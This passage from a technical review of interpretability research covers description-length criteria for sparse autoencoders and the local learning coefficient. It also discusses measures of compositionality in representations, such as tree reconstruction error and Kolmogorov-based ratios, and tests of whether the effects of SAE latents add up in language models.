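The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last option, but it multiplies B by log₂ D where the formula adds them. With the correct figure, the SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also favours the SAE because its code loses some information (it explains 93 per cent of the variance), while the other two lose none. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the bits needed to describe the decoder, which is reasonable for 25,000 latents but absurd for a dictionary with 50,257¹²⁸ entries.

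Sparsity alone would favour the last option, because it has only one active latent, but description length penalises its enormous dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared SAEs of different sizes that were trained on images of handwritten digits and had the same reconstruction error. The latents of narrow SAEs were small fragments of digits, and those of very wide SAEs resembled whole memorised digits. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that could belong to several digits.

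Description length also gives a criterion for feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones. Suppose two features, A and B, are each present in 10 per cent of inputs, independently. An SAE can give each its own latent, or it can use three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. The second option is always sparser, and here it averages 0.19 active latents instead of 0.20. But specifying which latents are active takes 0.954 bits per input, compared with 0.938 for the first option. If A and B are each still present in 10 per cent of inputs but occur together in 9 per cent, the three latents take only 0.598 bits and the split is worth making.

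A short code may still be hard to understand. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that zipping a file does not generally make it easier to understand. To address this problem, the 2024 proposal adds a condition called independent additivity. People must be able to understand each latent separately, and the explanation of several latents together must be the sum of their separate explanations.

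All this measures the length of an explanation of the activations. One can divide the total among the latents, but a latent's share mostly reflects how often it is active. Sending whether a comma latent is on takes more bits than sending whether an irony latent is on because commas are more common, but that doesn't make commas the more complex feature.

### How many features does a layer use?

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses SAEs to estimate how many features a layer effectively has. It adds up each latent's activation over many inputs and divides by the total for all latents, which gives the latent's share pᵢ. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

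F = e^H(p), where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If four features have equal shares, H is 1.39 and F is 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, H is 0.94 and F is 2.56. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition, so in a layer with two neurons it is 2 for the first example and 1.28 for the second.

F measures how many features share the layer's activity and how evenly they share it. The paper interprets F as the minimum number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, but the second example shows why we shouldn't take this literally. If four features can occur in any combination, they need four perpendicular directions to avoid interference, however unequal their shares are. The paper recommends using F to compare networks rather than as an exact count.

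In toy models that compress 20 features into 5 neurons, the SAE-based estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the model's weights. The estimate can depend on the SAE, however. It kept growing with dictionary size when the sparsity penalty was weak, but levelled off when the penalty was stronger.

One experiment tracked F during grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. The network learned addition modulo 53 and was trained on 40 per cent of the possible pairs. F fell sharply just as the network began to generalise. This fits the idea that the network replaced a large lookup table with a more compact method, though the experiment used only one random seed.

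Another set of experiments tested Elhage and colleagues' suggestion that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes. If so, adversarial training, which includes such inputs in the training data, should reduce superposition. It often did in image classifiers with ten classes, by up to 60 per cent, but with only two classes F rose to as much as twice its original value. Wide networks also tended to gain features where narrow ones lost them. In ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. More robust networks therefore don't always have less superposition, although superposition could still contribute to vulnerability in some networks.

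F is a property of a layer's representation. A layer with four effective features could have four colour detectors or four detectors for kinds of irony.

### The complexity of a whole network

Counting a network's parameters, its adjustable values, is a poor way to measure how much it has learned, because engineers can often remove many of them with little effect. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, instead measure how precisely the parameters have to be set. They start from a trained network and consider all nearby settings whose loss (the average error that training reduces) is within a tolerance ε of the original. Let V(ε) be the volume of this region. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks roughly as a power of it:

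V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. There can also be a logarithmic factor, which­ leaves the exponent unchanged.

Suppose a network has two parameters and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The region is then a disc, and halving ε halves its area, so λ is 1. If the loss is instead w₁²w₂⁴, it is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the region extends far along both axes. Halving ε now reduces the area by only 16 per cent, and λ is ¼. λ is the number of extra bits we need to specify the region each time we halve ε. In a conventional statistical model, where every parameter setting gives a different function, λ is half the number of parameters. In neural networks, many settings give the same function, so the LLC can be far lower.

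Nobody can directly measure the volume of such a region in a space with millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC from changes in the loss. They let the parameters wander randomly, with a pull that keeps them close to the trained values, and record the average rise in loss. They then multiply this rise by n / ln n, where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, an average rise of 0.02 would give an LLC of about 92.

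They tested the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where theory gives the correct LLC, and found its estimates accurate. They then trained ResNet-18 on small photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower LLC and better accuracy on new images, even though most of the networks reached almost zero loss on the training data.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this to two-part codes. They prove that some two-part code exceeds the ideal length by about λ log n, so λ determines how fast the model part lengthens as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that the network can represent the true distribution exactly. Language data do not strictly meet these conditions, but in experiments on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters,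 a higher LLC generally meant that the researchers could compress the model less before its loss rose by a fixed amount. When they compressed it by storing the weights with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

The LLC also avoids part of the grue problem. Lau and colleagues prove that it stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of the parameters, so relabelling them makes no difference. But description length still depends on the architecture, much as it would on a choice of language, because the code of Urdshals and colleagues gives shorter descriptions to functions that occupy more of the parameter space. If an architecture made "grue" easier to represent than "green", grue would count as simpler. This may be what we want when describing that particular network.

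For large transformers, the type of network behind most language models, nobody knows the true LLC, so estimates can only be checked indirectly, for example against compressibility. The theory is incomplete even for small networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives a new upper bound because an earlier one was sometimes far from the known values. In the grokking experiment, the LLC had a correlation of 0.908 with F, but it declined smoothly while F dropped suddenly. Two quantities that both fall during a single training run will usually correlate, so the correlation is weak evidence that the LLC and F measure the same thing.

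*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes estimating the volume instead of the exponent, which makes it easier to compare unrelated networks. It also notes that researchers have applied the LLC to components of networks. But a component is a group of weights, and a feature may depend on many such groups, so the LLC of a component does not directly give the complexity of a feature.

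### Is a simpler explanation a better one?

Interpretability researchers sometimes have to choose between explanations that both appear to work. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two contradictory accounts of how one model performs an algorithmic task. Its Explanatory Virtues Framework collects properties from the philosophy of science that should make an explanation more likely to be true, including accuracy, falsifiability, success on new data and simplicity.

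They illustrate the need for simplicity with a complete record of every calculation a network performs on an input. The record is perfectly accurate and makes testable claims, but it is as complicated as the network itself and gives almost no insight. Conspiracy theories show a different danger. They can fit the known facts and connect them better than the official account does, at the price of a great deal of hidden machinery. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary, which they define using the score

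log(accuracy) − complexity

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change improves this score. Adding a special case for an observation that doesn't fit improves the score only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the added complexity.

Most philosophers accept that simpler theories are better, other things being equal, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* describes a long history of attempts to justify this preference. The mathematics of short programs may not justify it. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that Solomonoff's method is good because it is reliable across a very wide range of possible data sources, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds to this explanation.

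Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three kinds of simplicity, which are parsimony (the number of entities in an explanation), conciseness (its description length given some background theory) and Kolmogorov complexity. The choice between them matters in the GPT-2 example, where the best code has one active latent by parsimony but 65 by conciseness. They credit the switch from parsimony to conciseness with solving several problems for SAEs, including unwanted feature splitting. That seems premature, since the 2024 paper supports its claim about splitting with a toy calculation and its choice of dictionary size with handwritten digits.

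The right measure of simplicity for interpretability is an open question. One promising candidate is the amount of computation needed to check an explanation, rather than its length in bits. In the compact proofs approach, researchers turn an explanation into a proof that the model performs at least at a certain level, then measure how much computation it takes to check the proof. A good explanation gives a strong guarantee and takes little computation to check, though nobody yet knows how to do this for much larger models. A claim with a short description can still take a lot of computation to check. For example, it takes one line to state that a network detects whether an odd number of twenty switches are on, but without some insight into how the network does it, checking the claim means running all 1,048,576 combinations.

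## Is a representation built from reusable parts?

People can understand "book thieves steal" the first time they hear it because they know the words and how English combines them. Philosophers and linguists explain this with the principle of compositionality: the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine the meaning of the whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), most current research on meaning assumes this principle. A neural network could benefit from the same property. A vision model that combines one part for the animal with another for the background should be able to represent a cow on a beach even if every cow in its training data stood in a field.

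In 1970, the logician Richard Montague stated the principle as an equation. Suppose a rule of grammar F joins the expressions a and b, and m assigns each expression its meaning. The language is compositional if every such rule has a matching function G for which

m(F(a, b)) = G(m(a), m(b))

The principle also applies outside sentences. On road signs, for example, a red circle with a diagonal bar forbids left turns or trucks, depending on the picture inside it. To apply the principle to a network, we replace meanings with activations. But we have to know what the parts are before we can ask how they combine, and activations have no marked boundaries between parts.

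### Why the textbook principle does not give a measurement

Montague's equation requires only that some function G exists, and that function can be a lookup table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary language, Crypto-English, that is the same as English except that "Elephants are grey" and "Julius Caesar conquered Gaul" swap meanings. Nobody could work out the swap from the words. Yet if English satisfies the equation, so does Crypto-English, because G can be the usual rule plus two exceptions.

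Zadrozny's *From compositional to systematic semantics* (1994) proves that one can encode any assignment of meanings as a compositional one, and concludes that the standard definition of compositionality is formally vacuous. The encoding replaces the original meanings with richer ones, from which one can recover the originals. Several philosophers objected to the argument, and Lappin and Zadrozny defend it in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*. The original meanings can still fail Montague's test, which requires that exchanging two words with exactly the same meaning never changes the meaning of a sentence. But the test rules out almost nothing in a neural network. Two different words hardly ever produce identical activations, so a lookup table that treats every combination separately can pass it.

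The principle also allows only a yes-or-no answer. English has idioms such as "kick the bucket", and many words change meaning with context, so a strict test would put English in the same class as a code with no regularity.

To remedy this, Zadrozny's *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality* proposes looking for the simplest semantics that satisfies the principle. His example is a language of 1,000 two-word sentences, made from 10 verbs and 100 nouns, in which only "kick bucket" is an idiom. Tables that list every meaning satisfy the principle but take about 30,000 symbols. A grammar with a general rule and a few special ones for the idiom takes fewer than 300. Every further idiom would need another special rule, so compositionality becomes a matter of degree, measured by the length of the grammar.

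### Measures that need to know the parts

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing inputs whose parts they know. In a typical experiment, one network (the speaker) receives an object with a colour and a shape and sends a short message. A second network (the listener) has to identify the object from the message. The researchers then check whether the messages reflect the colours and shapes.

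A common measure is topological similarity, also called topographic similarity. It is the correlation, across all pairs of objects, between the distance separating two objects and the distance separating their messages. Suppose the first letter of a message gives the shape (a for circle, b for square) and the second gives the colour (c for red, d for blue). Objects that differ in one attribute then have messages that differ in one letter, objects that differ in both have messages that differ in both letters, and the correlation is 1. Now suppose c and d swap meanings after b, so a red square is "bd" and a blue square is "bc". The correlation falls to −0.5, although the code still follows a short rule.

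Natural languages have many rules of this kind. For example, "good" means good at cooking in "good cook" and good at climbing in "good climber". In *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) tested seven measures on nine artificial codes for 25 colours and 25 shapes. Some of the codes used negation, or gave symbols a meaning that depended on their order or context. Most of the measures, including topological similarity, detected compositionality in only the simplest of these codes. Only tree reconstruction error gave all of them high scores.

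Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, defined this error by trying to rebuild each representation from its parts. The experimenter chooses a rule for combining parts, such as addition, and then searches for a vector for each part so that the combinations come as close as possible to the real representations. For n inputs with two parts each, the error is

TRE = (1/n) × Σ distance(zᵢ, aᵢ ∗ bᵢ)

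where zᵢ is the network's representation of input i, aᵢ and bᵢ are the fitted vectors for its parts, and ∗ is the combining rule. Suppose a network represents a red circle as 3, a red square as 5, a blue circle as 4 and a blue square as 6. If red is 1, blue is 2, circle is 2 and square is 4, addition reproduces all four numbers and the error is 0. If the blue square is 10 instead, no choice of values works, and even the best one is off by an average of 1.

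The error depends on which rules are allowed. If the rule may include the clause "for blue squares, add 4", the error returns to 0. Andreas proves that when every input has its own combination of parts, some rule always achieves zero error. The experimenter therefore has to restrict the rules in advance, and the result measures compositionality only relative to the rules allowed.

Andreas applied the measure to vectors for two-word phrases, with addition as the rule for combining words. The phrases with the lowest error included "application form" and "polo shirt", and those with the highest included "lip service" and "nest egg". Across a set of compound nouns, the correlation between error and human ratings of compositionality was −0.34, which has the right sign but is fairly weak. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) adapts the method to language models. It uses a syntax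 tree to split each phrase in two, takes the model's vectors for the halves, and fits the function that best predicts the vector of the whole phrase.

Low error can also accompany poor communication. Andreas trained 100 pairs of speakers and listeners, withholding a third of the possible objects from training. Pairs whose messages had a lower error showed a smaller gap in performance between familiar and new objects (r = 0.50), but they also tended to communicate worse overall (r = 0.57 between error and reward). Many of the low-error languages were trivial. A speaker that sends the same message for every object conveys nothing, yet its messages are easy to rebuild from parts.

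### A ratio of description lengths

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, try to solve all of these problems at once. They call a representation compositional if it expresses a lot yet is a simple function of parts. They identify the parts from the representation itself, by looking for the shortest program that prints it. The length of that program is the representation's Kolmogorov complexity, K(Z), where Z is the table of a layer's activations for N inputs.

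They assume that the program describes each activation with a "sentence", a sequence of symbols from a small vocabulary. The sentences are written in a code that exists only to make the description short, not in English. The program has four components.

- The language, p_w, gives the probability of every possible sentence. Describing it takes K(p_w) bits.
- The sentences, W, identify the N activations. A sentence with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so common sentences are cheap. Together they take K(W | p_w) = −Σ log₂ p_w(wₙ) bits.
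- The semantics, f, is the function that turns a sentence into an activation. Describing it takes K(f) bits.
- The error correction makes up for whatever the semantics gets wrong. The semantics outputs a bell curve around its predicted activation, and the further the real one lies from the centre, the more bits the correction takes. The total is K(Z | W, f) = −Σ log₂ p(zₙ; f(wₙ)).

The sum of the four terms is K(Z), provided that the language, sentences and semantics are the ones that make it as small as possible. If someone already has the sentences, only the last two terms remain. Compositionality is the ratio

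C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W) = (language + sentences + semantics + error) / (semantics + error)

Here are two invented representations, which differ only in their semantics:

| Component | Simple rule (bits) | Lookup table (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 50 | 50 |
| Sentences | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Semantics | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Error | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Total, K(Z) | 15,050 | 53,050 |
| Given the sentences, K(Z \| W) | 5,000 | 43,000 |
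| C(Z) | 3.0 | 1.2 |

A lookup table is large because it needs an entry for every sentence. With a vocabulary of ten words and four-word sentences, that is 10,000 entries. If each word has its own vector and the semantics joins the vectors, ten entries are enough.

C(Z) is also correctly low when every activation is the same. The sentences then take almost no bits, so the numerator and denominator are nearly equal and the ratio is close to 1. A representation that varies smoothly also scores low, because sequences of symbols can only approximate it, with large error.

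In some experiments the language is already known, for example when the sentences are a speaker's messages or English text. Elmoznino and colleagues then fix the sentences as Wᴸ and calculate

Cᴸ(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | Wᴸ)

This version measures how simply a given language maps onto a representation. It is easier to estimate because it doesn't require searching for the sentences.

### The ratio depends on the number of inputs

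The sentences and error corrections take more bits with every additional input, but the program has to describe the language and the semantics only once. Suppose the figures in the table are for 1,000 inputs, so each input adds 10 bits of sentence and 3 bits of error. For N inputs, the representation with the simple rule scores

C = (2,050 + 13N) / (2,000 + 3N)

The lookup table has 40,050 and 40,000 in place of the two constants.

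| Inputs | Simple rule | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.01 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 4.13 | 2.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.33 | 4.29 |

As the number of inputs grows, both scores approach 13/3, or about 4.33. With a million inputs, the ratio barely distinguishes a simple rule from a lookup table, which is its main purpose. If there were no error, both scores would grow without limit. C(Z) is therefore comparable only between representations with the same number of inputs, and the choice of that number determines how much a complicated semantics affects the score.

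### Tests on artificial representations

Elmoznino and colleagues tested the definition on representations they generated, each with 1,000 samples. In the basic version, a sentence has 16 words from a vocabulary of ten. Each word stands for four numbers, and the program joins these into a list of 64 numbers and adds a little noise. They then varied one setting at a time and compared C(Z) with topological similarity.

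When sentences became longer but the representation stayed the same size, C(Z) rose and topological similarity fell. The rise in C(Z) makes sense because more parts then contribute to the whole. As the vocabulary grew, C(Z) rose to a peak and then declined. A language with one word can express nothing, and one with a huge vocabulary and short sentences is close to a list of labels. But topological similarity was highest for the vocabulary of one word.

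When each word stood for more numbers, C(Z) fell and topological similarity rose. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that C(Z) should fall because the words become more complicated while the ways of combining them stay the same. But most of the fall in C(Z) probably comes from noise, because by their formulas every 16 extra dimensions add 10 numbers to the table of word meanings and 16,000 noise values to the error term.

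Context dependence was tested by giving meanings to groups of words instead of single words. The two measures agreed in this test, and both fell as the groups became larger. The table of meanings grows from 40 numbers for single words to 800 for pairs and 160,000 for groups of four.

In the final tests, a grammar combined the words in a tree, with a separate matrix for each grammatical rule. Grammars with more rules had a lower C(Z). Topological similarity was only loosely related to the number of rules and varied a lot between random draws from the same grammar.

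Elmoznino and colleagues calculated every term in these tests from the known generating programs, and they describe this as an exact calculation of C(Z). It isn't always exact, because the generating program may not be the shortest one. With groups of four words, the table contains 160,000 numbers but the whole representation contains only 64,000, so a shorter program could leave out the entries that no sentence uses. Using the shorter program would change the scores but probably not their order. A bigger limitation is that the tests check whether the formula matches intuition when we already know the parts, not whether anyone can find the parts of a trained network.

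### Tests on languages

Elmoznino and colleagues used prequential coding to estimate K(Z | Wᴸ) for known languages. They trained a small network to predict the representation from the sentence, starting with very few examples. They counted the bits needed to correct its predictions for the next batch, added that batch to the training data, and repeated this until they had used all the data. The total is small when the mapping is simple, because the network learns it quickly.

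They first applied this to a communication game with 64 objects and two-word messages. After ordinary training, the speaker's language had a Cᴸ of 1, the lowest possible value, meaning that the relation between messages and objects was completely arbitrary. The score was higher with iterated learning, in which the experimenters periodically reset the networks and train them on the previous generation's messages. Languages that are hard to learn tend not to survive this process. Topological similarity was also higher with iterated learning, but none of its values can be interpreted as clearly as a Cᴸ of 1.

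The second experiment used about 414,000 English image captions, which a model translated into French, Spanish, German and Japanese. Vectors from a multilingual language model represented the captions' meanings. The five languages scored nearly the same, with Japanese slightly higher. Topological similarity was close to zero for most of them and −0.2 for Japanese, which is hard to make sense of.

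Elmoznino and colleagues take the result as support for the view that all natural languages are about equally compositional, but the support is weak. They assumed that K(Z) was the same for every language instead of measuring it, so the scores are only relative. The sentences were machine translations of the same captions, and developers train multilingual embedding models to give translations similar vectors, so much of the similarity between the languages may come from the method.

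Nobody can compute C(Z) exactly, because that would require finding the shortest possible program. Elmoznino and colleagues did not estimate it for any trained network. They suggest doing so by training an autoencoder that turns each activation into a sequence of symbols and back, but such autoencoders are often unstable in training, and the estimate could depend on their design. It would also be too high if the shortest program for the activations had some other form. An SAE can be seen as a more restricted version of this autoencoder, with latents in place of symbols and a semantics that only adds up directions.

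### Structure that appears when parts combine

In October 2026, Elmoznino and colleagues published a different definition, which needs neither sentences nor a semantics. They divide an object, such as a text, an image or a dataset, into parts and ask whether modelling the parts together reveals any structure that separate models miss. The model of each part, and of the whole, comes from the shortest two-part description, so it contains the regularities but not the noise. If x consists of the parts x_a and x_b, the amount of novel compositional structure is

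C(x_a, x_b → x) = K(m_x | m_a, m_b)

This is the number of bits it takes to describe the model of the whole to someone who already has the models of the parts.

Elmoznino and colleagues compare a model to a library of reusable functions in a computer program. Suppose two programs each contain the same 500-character block once. Moving the block into a library doesn't shorten either program on its own. But if we join the programs, we can store the block once and refer to it twice with 10 characters each time, which takes 520 characters instead of 1,000. The novel structure is the new 500-character entry in the joint library.

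If each program had already used the block many times, both libraries would contain it and joining the programs would add no novel structure. Joining two unrelated programs also adds none, because the joint library is just the two old ones combined. Novel structure therefore differs from algorithmic mutual information, K(x_a) + K(x_b) − K(x_a, x_b), which measures how much shorter a joint description is than two separate ones. Two programs that already have the same library have high mutual information, even though joining them creates no novel structure.

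We can repeat the comparison at every scale, for example by joining words into sentences and sentences into chapters, to get a profile of where new structure appears. The profile avoids the problem that C(Z) has with the number of inputs. If all the data are independent samples from one source, new structure stops appearing once there are enough samples to determine the model.

The new definition still requires someone to choose how to divide the object. Elmoznino and colleagues conjecture that the natural division is the one that produces the most novel structure in total, but they haven't shown this. They also haven't applied the definition to a network's activations, and it isn't obvious whether the parts should be groups of neurons, layers or sets of inputs. The objection that sophistication allows too many models also applies to this definition, so in practice the answer depends on which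 models we allow.

For strings, Elmoznino and colleagues allowed only grammars, whose rules name repeated patterns and can refer to one another. They started with random strings of 128 symbols and used an evolutionary algorithm to increase the novel structure at five scales, from joining pieces of four symbols to joining the two halves. They also evolved other strings to have as much total structure as possible. The compositional strings had more deeply nested patterns, even though their grammars had fewer and shorter rules. In a similar experiment with small images, the compositional images had repeated motifs and consistent colours, while those with the most total structure often consisted of many unrelated bands. Both experiments support the distinction between compositional structure and structure in general. However, the image experiment used only three random seeds, and the researchers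 concede that it is hard to judge objectively whether the images have a hierarchy.

### Do trained models add up their parts?

Tests on trained language models usually return to known parts and a fixed rule for combining them. In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's vector for a sentence is roughly the sum of vectors for the concepts in it. They used 2,458 sentences, each labelled with three or four concepts, such as location, theatre name and film genre. The sentences covered 90 different combinations of 47 concepts, and they averaged the vectors of all sentences with the same combination.

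They then ran a stricter test than plain reconstruction. They left out one combination at a time, fitted a vector for each concept on the others, and added the relevant vectors to predict the vector for the missing combination. As a baseline, they repeated everything with the concept labels shuffled. The table gives the cosine similarity between the predicted and real vectors (1 means the same direction) and how often the correct combination was among the five closest to the prediction.

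| Model | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | In top five | In top five, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

Addition clearly captures part of the structure in all three models, which all date from early 2024 or before. Because Guo and colleagues averaged the vectors, the result applies to typical sentences with a given combination of concepts and may not hold for individual ones.

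Cosine similarity needs to be compared with a shuffled baseline because it can be high simply because a model's vectors all point in similar directions. This accounts for much of Llama's cosine similarity, which is the highest. The effect is even clearer in an untrained version of BERT, where cosine similarity is 0.988 for both the real and the shuffled labels.

Guo and colleagues' figures for BERT don't quite support their conclusion that additive structure increases steadily during training. The advantage over the shuffled labels was largest after 20,000 training steps (0.88 against 0.77) and had shrunk by the end of training (0.95 against 0.91). The correct combination was in the top five 44 per cent of the time before training and 48 per cent after two million steps. Some of the additive structure may come from the words in the input, which even a random network partly preserves.

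They also report that compositionality drops abruptly in SBERT's last layer, but most of the apparent drop seems to reflect vectors that are more spread out, not parts that combine less well. The cosine similarity falls from 0.94 to 0.78, while the shuffled baseline falls further, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the advantage of the real labels more than doubles. The share of correct combinations in the top five falls only from 62 to 59 per cent.

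A prediction may fail because of the labels rather than the model. For instance, a theatre's name can reveal its location, so a sentence labelled only as containing a theatre name may also contain the concept of location, which the labels leave out. The prediction will then be wrong even if the model adds up its concepts perfectly.

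## Do the effects of features add up?

An SAE describes an activation as a sum, but the layers that follow are nonlinear, so removing two latents together may change the output by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. This matters because researchers usually study latents one at a time and then combine their findings to explain a behaviour, or switch on several latents together to steer a model.

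### Where interactions come from

One source of non-additive effects is attention, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write the score that determines where an attention head attends as a sum of products. Each product pairs a feature at the token that receives information with a feature at the token that supplies it. If either feature is missing, the product is zero, so removing both features changes the product no more than removing one.

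Normalisation also stops effects from adding up, because it rescales an activation by its overall size and so makes each feature's effect depend on all the others. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) obtains direct effects that add up by holding attention and normalisation fixed for one prompt and replacing the remaining nonlinear layers with an interpretable substitute. Because the method holds attention fixed, its graphs can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another.

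Backup components can produce large interactions. When GPT-2 small continues "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help it write "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing these backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

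*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses logic gates to describe how the effects of components combine. If two components form an AND gate, removing one does as much damage as removing both. If they form an OR gate, removing only one does almost no damage. If they form an ADDER gate, the two effects add up. In GPT-2 small, the OR gates the researchers found mostly joined components with the same function, while the AND gates typically joined components with different functions.

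### The SAE Additivity Residual

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure how far the effects of SAE latents depart from a sum. Their "compositionality" concerns effects on a model's output, not the length of a description. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active latents at one layer and one token, keep a subset S of them, and remove the rest:

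h(S) = h₀ + Σ zᵢdᵢ, over the latents i in S

zᵢ is the strength of latent i and dᵢ is its direction. The fixed part h₀ contains everything else in the activation, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 latents reproduces the original activation exactly. The rest of the model then runs normally, and they record one number, g(S). For subject–verb agreement, g(S) is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

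Next, they fit an additive model, which has a constant and one effect for each latent:

a(S) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, over the latents i in S

The SAE Additivity Residual, or SAR, is the share of the variance in g that the best such model leaves unexplained:

SAR₁ = (average squared error of the best additive model) / (variance of g)

SAR₂ is the same quantity for a model that also has a term for every pair of latents. Suppose there are only two latents, and the output is 0 with neither, 1 with either one alone, and 3 with both.

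| Latents kept | Output | Best additive prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| First only | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Second only | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Both | 3 | 2.75 | 0.25 |

The interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. The outputs have a variance of 1.1875 and the average squared error is 0.0625, so SAR₁ is 0.0625/1.1875, or about 0.05. Adding a pair term removes the error, so SAR₂ is 0.

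Although SAR₁ is only 0.05 here, someone who measured each latent alone and added the results would predict 2 for both together, when the answer is 3. SAR is lower than this error suggests because the additive model is fitted to all the combinations. Each latent adds 1 when the other is absent and 2 when the other is present, so the model uses the average, 1.5. SAR therefore measures the error of the best additive model, which can be much smaller than the error from adding effects measured one latent at a time.

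Ma and colleagues prove that SAR₁ equals the share of the variance due to interactions, provided that each latent is kept or removed independently. If each latent has a one-half chance of being kept, each pair contributes its squared interaction divided by 16 to this variance, with the interaction averaged over all settings of the other latents. The 0.0625 in the example above is this 1/16. Interactions among three or more latents add further terms.

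Under this formula, a perfect AND gate, whose output is 1 only when both latents are present, has a SAR₁ of ⅓. A perfect OR gate has the same value, because its interaction has the same size but the opposite sign, and squaring removes the sign. SAR₁ reaches 1 for an XOR gate, whose output is 1 only when exactly one of the two latents is present, because neither latent has any effect on average.

Someone choosing which latents to combine may only need to know which of two subsets gives the higher output. A second theorem shows that SAR₁ is an upper limit on the best additive model's ordering error, which counts pairs of subsets in the wrong order and gives more weight to pairs whose outputs differ a lot. SAR₁ can be above zero even when there are no such errors, as in the two-latent example, where the additive model never reverses the order of two different outputs.

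### How additive are the latents of language models?

The main experiments used Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six behaviours: copying a name, subject–verb agreement, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, comparing numbers, and the "Mary and John" task. Sixteen latents have 65,536 subsets, so Ma and colleagues sampled 384 for each prompt, using 256 for fitting and the other 128 for testing. The reported SAR is therefore a prediction error on new subsets, which includes some fitting error as well as the interactions themselves.

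At the main layer studied in each model, the median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so the effects of single features explained over 90 per cent of the variance for a typical prompt. Adding effects for pairs of features still improved the predictions in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. Mean rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the test subsets, rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959.

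The pairwise model has 137 coefficients and the additive one only 17, so it might do better just because it is more flexible. To test this, a control model replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen terms for groups of three latents. The pairwise model ranked subsets better than the control in all 18 settings, which suggests that pairs contain much of the structure that the additive model misses. However, rank fidelity was already near 0.98, so there was little room for improvement.

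The additive model fit less well for steering. The researchers took 16 latents that earlier work had selected for improving Llama's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and added their directions to the activations, each at its own layer. They tried 1,024 combinations and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions. The additive model left 64 per cent of the variance unexplained. Including interactions between pairs of latents reduced this to 39 per cent and raised rank fidelity from 0.5874 to 0.7790.

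Adding pairs raised rank fidelity from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.42 in law. Each subject had only 100 questions, so a model with 137 coefficients could easily have fitted noise. Accuracy also jumps when an answer flips from wrong to right, whereas a difference between two scores changes smoothly. Some of the high SAR in steering may therefore come from the choice of accuracy as the output and not from the latents.

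*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports more encouraging results for pairs of steering directions, such as one for language and one for conciseness. Earlier studies had found that such directions interfere, but here simply adding two directions could work if each was applied at the layer where it worked best alone. The two findings are compatible, because both attributes can appear in the output even if their combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects.

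### Does the additivity come from the SAE?

A low SAR could mean only that the rest of the model is nearly linear. If it were exactly linear, SAR₁ would be zero for *any* set of directions, including meaningless ones. Ma and colleagues therefore compared the latents with random rotations of them. A rotation replaces the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them, which span the same subspace and have the same sum. They used 100 prompts per setting and eight rotations for each prompt.

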